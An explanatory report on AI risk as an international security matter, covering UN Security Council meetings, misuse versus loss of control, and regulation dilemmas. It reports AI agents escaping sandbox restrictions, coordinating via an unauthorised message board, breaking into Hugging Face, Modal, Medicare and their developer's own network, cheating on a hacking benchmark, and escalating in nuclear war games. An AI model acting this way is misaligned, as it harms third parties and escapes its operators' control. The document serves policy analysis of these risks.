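# Why AI risk is treated as a matter for international security institutions and not only for national regulators

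## What does it mean to treat AI as a matter of international security?

On 23 September 2026 the United Nations Security Council, the fifteen-state body responsible for international peace and security, held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most capable AI systems, including the risk that people lose control of them. France called the meeting after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers that summer. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gives those incidents as the reason for the meeting in Puel's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, the head of the AI platform Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed the Council.

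Governments usually deal with risky technologies at home, by writing safety rules for things like cars, medicines or power stations and having a national regulator apply them. A national regulator is a public authority that makes or enforces rules for companies and products under the law of one country (or, for the European Union, one bloc). An international security institution is a body that states have set up to prevent war or control dangerous weapons, such as the Security Council or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to bombs. France's initiative raised the question of whether AI should stay with regulators or also go to international security institutions. A state can use both, as with nuclear power, where a national authority licenses the reactor and the IAEA keeps account of the fuel. The disagreement is over whether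 AI is similar enough to nuclear power to be handled the same way.

### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that diplomats had in mind in 2023 would not qualify today. This makes a treaty on frontier AI harder to draft than one on plutonium, a substance whose properties do not change.

A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful or military ends. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Security Council in 2023 that a system that helps people understand biology may also help someone construct a biological weapon (machine-made transcript, Diplo Foundation's *UNSC meeting* page). The danger here comes more from know-how than from equipment. France based its argument in 2026 on the same point. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center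 on International Cooperation, France held that AI makes dual-use expertise in cyber, biological and chemical matters easier to obtain, and that this brings AI within the Council's remit.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. If a system disobeys and its operators switch it off a minute later, they have not lost control of it. In September 2025, Bengio told the Council he believed AI could come to "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control", an extreme case of loss of control, and asked governments to plan for this even if the probability was small (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025, automatic transcript).

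The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters for policy because governments know how to deter, arrest or sanction people who intend harm. When operators lose control of a system, there may be nobody who intended the harm, only a developer who failed to prevent it.

### A regulator and a security institution compared

Suppose a company in country A trains a frontier model, and a gang in country B uses it to find flaws in hospital software in country C, then shuts the hospitals down. This is misuse. If the model instead broke into the hospitals by itself during a test and the company could not stop it, that would be loss of control.

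National regulators and the Security Council have authority over different parties. A's regulator has authority over the company. C's regulator may have some too, since the company has to obey C's law if it sells its product there, and a large market gives a regulator leverage over foreign firms. Neither regulator has authority over the gang, which answers only to B's police and courts. The Security Council can bind A and B as states, whether or not they agree, but it can reach the company and the gang only through those two governments, which have to turn its decision into domestic law.

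Regulators and the Council also differ in what allows them to act. Regulators apply rules that legislators or officials wrote in advance, so they can act before anyone is hurt. A rule might require tests on any model whose training took more than a set amount of compute (computing power, measured in arithmetic operations), or a report within days of a serious failure. The Council can discuss a subject whenever enough of its members want to, but Article 39 of the UN Charter requires it to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it takes binding measures under Chapter VII. The closed hospitals in C might amount to a threat to the peace if B's government had hired the gang or if C were preparing to strike back, but probably not if this was ordinary crime. The question is unsettled, and *Aware but Unwired*, a Center on International Cooperation study of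 the Council and AI, counts the unclear bearing of AI on Article 39 among five gaps in the Council's readiness.

A's regulator is best placed to inspect the model. Where the law allows, its officials can demand the company's test results, question staff and try out the model themselves, and they may find the gang's account in the usage records. Officials in C can examine the damaged hospital systems but must ask for any other evidence. If the company released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter, the gang could have run it on its own machines, leaving the company with no record of its use. A security institution can inspect only what states have agreed to open or the Council has ordered them to open. The IAEA, for example, accounts for, monitors and inspects nuclear material under safeguards agreements with the states concerned.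 No security institution has a comparable right to examine a company's AI model, so C depends on A's goodwill.

According to the record published by Diplo Foundation, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in 2023 that AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, because AI tools can move around the world and leave very little trace. He added that private companies lead in AI to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

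National regulators and international security institutions differ most in enforcement. A regulator can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model, and courts and police can enforce the order. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, which no regulator can do, but it relies on member states to carry out its decisions, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. The Council therefore cannot coerce the United States or China, where the leading AI developers are based.

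So the regulator has more power over the company than a security institution does. A security institution can help when the obstacle is a government, for example if B shelters the gang or A refuses to investigate what its company did. Even then, C has to show who was responsible. *Aware but Unwired* describes a Council built to respond to identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and argues that private companies, opaque algorithms and shared digital infrastructure make both harder to establish.

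The UN also includes bodies with different powers. The Security Council is small and can give states orders. The General Assembly gives each of the 193 member states one vote. It can make recommendations, open negotiations and create new bodies, but it cannot make a state change its conduct. In August 2025, for instance, it settled the terms of a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Security Council Report, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A treaty agency such as the IAEA binds only the states that join it or sign agreements with it. It has a permanent technical staff with a defined job, but it can do little by itself to punish a state that cheats, so the IAEA reports breaches to the Security Council. The Assembly could condemn the attack on C's hospitals and call for new rules, but only the Council could order B to hand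 over the gang. An agency for AI, if one existed, could check whether A had supervised its company.

### How AI reached the Security Council

The United Kingdom brought AI to the Council for the first time on 18 July 2023, for a meeting on its opportunities and risks for international peace and security. Speakers discussed early warning of conflicts, the safety of peacekeepers, disinformation, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. They also outlined the dangers that would fill the agenda three years later. Clark named misuse and unpredictability as the two qualities of AI systems that threatened global stability, and compared developers to people "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing the subject yet.

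Security Council members later held informal meetings on AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions one that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023 on topics including AI and hate speech. It was an Arria-formula meeting, a type that members host outside the Council's official programme.

The United States convened the second formal meeting on 19 December 2024. Guterres warned there of an AI arms race and of AI in nuclear weapons systems. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Council there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He argued that current systems could not really reason or plan, and that the superintelligent ones he expected in a decade or two would remain under human control (UN Security Council, *9821st meeting*, 2024).

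South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third formal meeting, an open debate, on 24 September 2025. According to Security Council Report, South Korea had circulated questions beforehand about how states could put AI to good use and what the most immediate risks of misuse were. None was about loss of control. Bengio raised that risk as a briefer, along with malicious use and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, described dual use without using the term. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, he told the Council that diplomats, peacebuilders and terrorists all now carried superhuman expertise in their smartphones.

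In 2026 the Council returned to AI three times in under three months. An informal dialogue on 2 September dealt with practical applications in preventing and resolving conflicts. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the 23 September briefing was the first to focus specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Latvia then chaired an open debate on 24 November about conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change, which covered drones and disinformation as well as AI. New technologies had a prominent place in Latvia's plans for its month as chair, as set out in the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026). At the debate, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI and for independent oversight, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails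 for AI* (2026) reports. An informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security had met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

The Council's discussions have moved from AI's general opportunities and risks towards frontier AI safety, but not steadily. September's briefing was a narrow meeting between two broad ones. By then, a permanent member treated loss of control as a reason to convene the Council, whereas earlier it had been one item in an expert's testimony.

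Interest outside the Council grew faster. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the September 2026 General Debate, the General Assembly's annual round of speeches by national leaders, compared with five statements four years earlier. At the close, the Assembly's president observed that more delegations had raised AI than climate change or human rights (尚, 2026, *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕*). The count measures only attention, since it includes leaders who want cheaper access to AI for developing countries as well as those who fear an AI-made pathogen.

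### Three claims that people run together

Treating AI as a matter of international security involves three separate claims: that its risks are international, that they bear on security, and that security institutions should govern them. Speakers at the UN often treat each claim as following from the one before, but evidence for one does little to support the others. A cyberattack that crosses a border shows that a risk is international. Showing that it bears on security requires a plausible path from the attack to conflict between states, or to harm on the scale of war. Whether the Security Council or a body like the IAEA could do anything about it depends on how such institutions perform.

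The claim that AI risk is international is the easiest of these to accept. Bengio told the Security Council in 2025 that the problem was not confined to one nation's border, and in September 2026 that individual countries could not contain the risks of frontier AI, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports. But air accidents and bank failures also cross borders, and states do not routinely bring them to the Council. When Guterres welcomed calls for a UN body on AI in 2023, he named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Only the IAEA is involved in controlling weapons. The aviation body agrees standards that national regulators apply, and the climate panel assesses research. Someone could accept Bengio's claims about borders and still conclude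 that regulators need to coordinate better.

LeCun's testimony in 2024 shows that someone can support international cooperation on AI without treating it as a security threat. He wanted data centres around the world to train a shared open model, and he wanted common regulation that did not hinder open-source models, but he did not think AI was much of a threat. That position was coherent, even though his description of the technology has held up poorly. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had coordinated through a message board that nobody authorised.

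Another worry is that calling AI a security issue could lead to what political scientists call securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. Some Security Council members seem to have had a similar worry in 2025. Security Council Report found them wary of framing AI narrowly as a security question and keener on addressing it in the General Assembly and specialised forums.

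Even if AI risk is both international and a security matter, it might not belong with the Security Council. States have discussed autonomous weapons, which are clearly a security subject, mainly in an expert group under a separate weapons convention. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* expresses doubt that a Council whose permanent membership reflects the world of 1945 can keep up with a technology that changes faster than diplomats reach consensus. Russia's delegate said in September 2026 that states should decide at the national level how to keep AI under human control (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*), and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against a drift "toward global governance".

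"Govern" could mean several things here. The Council might hold regular briefings, or endorse a principle such as human control over the use of force, without inspecting data centres or imposing sanctions. *Aware but Unwired* argues that the Council's debates already help to form international norms, but concedes that the permanent members do not agree enough even to create a subsidiary body dedicated to AI. Several of the governments that spoke in September may well want the briefings but oppose sanctions.

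## Which dangers from AI cross borders, and how could they threaten peace?

AI could threaten peace between states in four ways. People could misuse it against another country, developers could lose control of it, armed forces could rely on it in a crisis, or a government could fear that a rival's AI project will leave it defenceless. There is much more public evidence on misuse and loss of control than on the other two, because companies have published accounts of real cases, which armed forces rarely do.

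### Misuse in cyberattacks and biological weapons

Cyberattacks send harmful code across borders and often bring stolen data back. In September 2025, Anthropic found a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The group got into only a few of its targets, and the model sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work.

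Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state, though it published little of the evidence. Governments have spied on each other through computers for decades and have mostly tolerated it. AI could disrupt this tolerance by making attacks cheaper and therefore more common, and by making them possible for people who are less careful about the damage they cause. If an attack shut down a power grid and people died, the victim's government would have to decide under pressure, and with incomplete evidence, whether a foreign state had ordered it.

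Evaluations give a rough idea of what models can do with little human help. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which describes how Anthropic's model performed on a simulated company network. A complete takeover required 32 steps and, by the institute's estimate, about 20 hours of human work. The model took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished the exercise. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that it could take over a well-protected company's network.

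*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports results on a harder test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. For 700 of the tasks, at least one of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer before July 2026. That figure probably overstates the models' ability, because a single correct answer from any model counts as solving the task, and OpenAI found that its models sometimes cheated by looking for answers online.

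The break-ins of July 2026, which grew out of that test, are better evidence than the scores because the targets were real companies that did not know a test was under way. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Once open-source models do, their developers will be unable to cut off an attacker who runs a downloaded copy.

AI could spread the know-how for making biological weapons across borders, and the resulting disease could then cross them too. An engineered pandemic could kill as many people as a war, whether or not any government was involved. It could also set governments against each other, since each might suspect the other of releasing the pathogen. The United States and China have quarrelled for years over the origin of COVID-19, even though nobody has shown that anyone released that virus on purpose.

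The evidence that AI makes such an attack more likely is weaker. The UN's scientific panel on AI has warned that people could exploit AI for biological threats, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, but this does not establish how much AI would help them. In one of the few direct experiments, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience practical tasks related to making a virus. Half could use AI models, while the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

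That result offers limited reassurance. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The participants were novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same advice. The models also date from mid-2025, and developers have improved them a great deal since. Still, the trial shows that a model's good answers do not easily turn into skilled laboratory work, which is a reason to be cautious about biological evaluations that consist only of written questions.

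### Loss of control: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, for example by running commands or browsing the web. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training several research models as agents. For many of the training tasks it had turned off internet access and communication between agents. On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal server, asking other agents for a missing file. The server was meant for installing software, but agents found they could also write to it and came to use it as a message board. On 26 May an agent used the same server to reach the internet.

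An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. The first security incident began on 4 July, when heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the message board. OpenAI removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the messages, and then restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

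The agents were now working on ExploitGym. OpenAI had given them weaker safeguards than it puts on its products, to measure what the models could do. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck began to look for answers on other companies' systems. On 9 July one broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and found nothing useful. The next day an agent found passwords that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and on 11 July agents began running commands on Hugging Face's own servers. One agent described this in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

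Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company began to stop the tests. It linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Most already had the hidden codes, which they had worked out from material online. But they had read that ExploitGym's grader checks whether a model found the code in the intended way, so they kept attacking in search of a proper solution. OpenAI was using a different version of the grader, which did not check this.

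The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took complete control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. Yet the known damage was small. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. According to *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, Hugging Face found that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets, apparently related to the tests, and saw no sign of changes to its public models or software. This last finding matters most for other countries because developers worldwide download models from Hugging Face, so tampering there could have spread to their systems.

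OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents. The UN's scientific panel, in a press release for its brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions on and off for about two months, and the repair in early July held for a few days at most, so OpenAI could not reliably constrain them. It could still stop them once it understood what was happening, so this was far from the irreversible loss of control that Bengio had described to the Security Council.

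### The Anthropic cases and the Australian health database

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. In 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems, as it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to escape.

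In one incident, the model's fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and was installed by fifteen real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. In the third incident, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

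Anthropic at first mostly blamed the faulty test setup. In September, after a fuller investigation that also found a fourth incident, it changed its mind. It now thought the models had been biased towards believing that the internet was fake and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the booby-trapped package case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the case, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real network.

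The misbehaviour was also limited. Each of Anthropic's models worked alone, kept to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it had done. But the damage was somewhat worse than Anthropic first reported, because the model that attacked the company with the matching name had also deleted records.

The Australian case is the clearest example of an agent crossing a national border into a government's systems. On 23 September, the day the Security Council met, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The site published statistics on health spending. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). It bypassed access controls and obtained data that the government had not made public, according to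 Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). Health Tech World dates the access to June, while AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates it to 18 July.

The harm seems to have been slight. The site held totals and averages, and Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The case is troubling mainly because the agent was doing health research, which gave it no reason to break into anything. In the other incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic could say that they had told a model to hack something and it had hacked the wrong thing.

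Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases of the same kind. For example, its models worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. The company briefed the White House, notified the agencies, and found minimal real-world impact. States have not agreed on what counts as an AI incident, but most of these cases would not qualify if the term means an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm.

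### Do these incidents point to a danger to peace?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief two days before the Security Council meeting. The panel observed that failures of this kind can cross national borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. According to its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It suggested only that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security".

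Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated the case as a technical mystery about AI when it was a failure of corporate oversight, and overlooked ordinary corporate liability. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, also rejected the idea of a rogue machine. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had been set a task and had cheated.

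Careless companies and badly behaved models were probably both to blame. The critics have a good deal of evidence for carelessness. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, and Anthropic believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented its incidents. But Anthropic started out with roughly the critics' explanation and gave it up after six weeks of investigation, and the Australian case did not involve a hacking test at all. If carelessness is the whole explanation, national regulators with the power to fine companies may be enough. Fines would give companies a reason to be careful, but nobody yet knows how to train a model that can be relied on to stay within its limits.

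None of this brought states close to conflict. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the breach and the delay in reporting it, and ordered a forensic investigation. Australia is an ally of the United States. If the agent had entered a Chinese or Russian ministry's network, officials there would have seen an intrusion from American servers and might well have mistaken it for an American operation.

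How long such a mistake could last depends largely on the developer. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Australia waited about two or three months, depending on which date is right. Barrot, the French foreign minister, used the incidents to justify taking AI to the Council, and he thinks it would be naive to suppose that governments have heard about all of them. A government that receives a late explanation from a foreign company also has to decide whether to believe it. Loss of control could therefore plausibly lead to conflict through a misunderstanding of this kind, though none has happened yet.

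### Military use and nuclear command

Armed forces want AI partly because it is fast, but that speed also makes it dangerous in a crisis. Suppose two navies are shadowing each other, and each uses AI to interpret the other's movements. If one system classifies an exercise as preparation for an attack and the navy follows its recommendation to move ships forward, the other system may treat that move as confirmation of hostile intent. Officers on both sides could intervene, but they would worry about losing time if the enemy acted without waiting for its own officers.

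Guterres told the Council on 24 November 2026 that current wars were proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, Xinhua reports. He added that non-state armed groups as well as states could obtain these capabilities, and warned that AI could become an alibi for avoiding accountability. Targeting errors will mostly harm civilians in a war already under way, which is grave but does not by itself widen the war. An error can widen the war if it hits a third country. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States blamed faulty maps and databases, but many in China did not believe this, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings there. AI had no part in the bombing, but a system that proposes targets faster than analysts can check them makes such mistakes more likely.

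An AI system used in nuclear command could cause a disaster even without the authority to launch weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles after its satellites detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He distrusted the system partly because it was new. An officer who has watched an AI system give correct warnings for years may be less inclined to doubt it, and leaders with a few minutes to decide may not have time to question a warning.

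Guterres called the integration of AI with nuclear command and communications "a recipe for catastrophe" and said that only humans should decide on nuclear use. The American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, had affirmed the same principle in November 2024. That principle does not cover AI that sorts the warnings humans rely on to make the decision. Nuclear states keep secret how far they have gone in using AI for this purpose.

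Because so little is known about real systems, researchers have turned to war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in invented crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model announced a planned action and then chose its actual one, so it could bluff. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

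At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a concession, even when losing, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. In 86 per cent of the games, some action escalated further than the model had intended. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive as a known deadline approached.

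These numbers do not measure the chance that AI would start a nuclear war. Payne ran only 21 games and had no human players under the same rules for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game. The effect of deadlines suggests that the rules mattered a lot. Models may also recognize that they are in a game and act accordingly, a problem that Anthropic ran into when it tried to recreate its incidents in simulation. Developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones, which may behave differently.

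Officials might ask a language model for advice in a crisis. This is a more realistic danger than a model choosing whether to use nuclear weapons, which no government is known to allow. The study gives reason to doubt that the advice would be cautious, and suggests that a model that looks restrained in testing may behave differently under time pressure. It does not show how officials would respond to such advice, which matters at least as much.

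### Fear of a rival's decisive lead

States could also come into conflict over an AI system that nobody has used yet. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In their view, the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every intellectual task, might be able to disarm its rivals, perhaps by finding a way around their nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the system instead, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to fail.

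Rival states would also have the means to stop a bid for AI dominance, according to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. A rival could start with spying, then move to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, open attacks on power supplies and, as a last resort, bombing. Since every government knows this, none should expect to get away with an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear which actions would provoke which response, and to build data centres away from cities.

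Some of this is plausible. States have sabotaged weapons projects they feared, as with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. OpenAI's incident also suggests AI companies are vulnerable. In July, its own agents attacked its internal network for about six days before an alarm went off, although they started inside the network, and a foreign intelligence service would first have to break in.

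The comparison with nuclear deterrence is much weaker. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side gains by striking first because the other can still retaliate, whereas sabotage works only if it comes before the rival finishes its AI system. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, questioned the analogy soon after the paper appeared, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Attacking early looks more like preventive war, and a nuclear-armed state whose data centres had been bombed might retaliate.

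A government would also have to know when to act. Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss an advance in algorithms that lets a rival achieve more with less computing power. They may also see a breakthrough where there is none. Such false alarms are dangerous because a government may attack even when it thinks the threat is unlikely to be real. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival's training run will produce a decisive lead, and considers this outcome 100 times as bad as the consequences of sabotage. The expected harm from letting the run go ahead is then five times that from sabotage, so the government attacks.

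Sabotage might only delay a project. Developers can keep copies of a model in several places, and an attack could lead the victim to hide its next data centre and drop safety measures that slow it down. A lead in AI might also be too short to be decisive if other models soon match the abilities that OpenAI's agents showed in July, as the company expects. But a government's mistaken belief that a rival was about to win could start a conflict as easily as a correct one.

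No state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI project to prevent superintelligence, so the evidence for this danger rests on strategic reasoning and analogies. Guterres told the Council in November that commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry were driving an uncontrolled AI race, which makes the fear understandable. The race also gives governments a reason not to restrain their own companies.

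### Harms that spread and harms that divide states

Most of the AI harm recorded so far has crossed borders without threatening peace. The Australian breach was of this kind, as is most AI-assisted fraud and extortion. A person or machine in one country harms a victim in another, and neither government wanted it to happen. The two governments have broadly the same interests, so police forces and regulators can handle these cases if they cooperate.

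A harm of this kind can turn into a dispute between states when a government seems to be behind it or refuses to deal with those who are. In May 2021 a criminal gang seeking ransom shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. President Biden said that there was no evidence of Russian government involvement, but that the gang was in Russia and Moscow had some responsibility to deal with it. AI could lead to more disputes like this by enabling more gangs to attack vital infrastructure. Disputes could also arise if a company lost control of AI agents that then did serious damage abroad, and its government shielded it.

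An engineered pandemic does not fit this division well. It would spread like an ordinary cross-border harm, and states might unite against it. But if it killed enough people, it would be a security matter whether or not states quarrelled.

Military AI and the fear of a rival's lead are different because the states involved are already opponents. A false warning or a mistaken estimate of a rival's progress may harm nobody abroad until a government acts on it. Police cooperation does not help with this, and a regulator that supervises domestic companies can do little for a government worried about another country's army.

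## Why might national regulators not be enough?

A national regulator works for a government that cares mainly about its own country. It can enforce its rules only where its law applies, it usually has no authority over the armed forces, and its decisions can hurt people abroad who have no influence over it. Advocates of international oversight base an argument on each of these four limits. Each argument has good replies, and someone convinced by them could reasonably conclude that better national regulation would be enough.

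### Why a government might choose lax rules

Suppose that states X and Y have AI companies and state Z has none. X and Y can each regulate strictly or laxly. In this invented example, lax rules gain a state 8, because its companies grow faster, but add 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which every state would lose 100. Each lax state therefore adds 5 to every state's expected loss. If only X is lax, it gains 3 in expectation, while Y and Z each lose 5. If X and Y are both lax, they each end up at minus 2, and Z, which gained nothing, ends up at minus 10.

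| Who is lax | Results for X, Y and Z if the catastrophe costs 100 | Results for X, Y and Z if it costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| X only | 3, −5, −5 | −2, −10, −10 |
| X and Y | −2, −2, −10 | −12, −12, −20 |

When the catastrophe causes a loss of 100, X does better with lax rules whatever Y does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if Y is strict, and minus 2 instead of minus 5 if Y is lax. Y faces the same choice, so both choose lax rules and each loses 2, although both would have ended at 0 with strict rules. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better regulators would not help, because each regulator is already making the best choice for its own state. A treaty could help if each state agreed to be strict as long as the other was, and each could check that the other complied. Z would benefit most from the treaty but has no say in whether X and Y sign it.

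The dilemma disappears if the catastrophe is bad enough. If the loss from it is 200, going lax brings an expected loss of 10, which is more than the gain of 8. X and Y then each do better with strict rules whatever the other does, so they don't need a treaty. The same is true for any loss above 160, since 5 per cent of 160 is 8. This result is a strong argument for trusting national governments with the very worst risks, because a government that believes its own companies could kill much of its own population should want to stop them even if no other government does.

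A government's choice depends on how much it thinks lax rules raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200. A government that thinks lax rules add 5 percentage points to the risk expects to lose 10 from them, but one that thinks they add only 1 point expects to lose 2, and will choose lax rules if it gains more than that. Experts' estimates of these probabilities differ by far more than a factor of five.

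Rivalry can also recreate the problem. Suppose the harm from the catastrophe is 200, but lax rules are worth 12 to a state when the other is lax too, because a strict state would fall behind militarily. X still prefers to be strict if Y is strict, but if Y is lax, X gets minus 10 from strict rules and minus 8 from lax ones, so it goes lax as well. Each state is willing to be strict as long as it is confident that the other is. In this case, X and Y would need an international body to give them reliable information about each other, which is easier to provide than punishment.

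An agreement between X and Y might still not protect Z. If the catastrophe means a loss of 70, X and Y each have a net gain of 1 when both are lax, so they have no reason to make an agreement, while Z loses 7. Most countries are in roughly Z's position, so they have reason to want a forum where they have a vote.

Competition between countries seems to push governments towards lax rules. The Trump administration has generally favoured deregulation because it fears losing the American lead over China, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked AI companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

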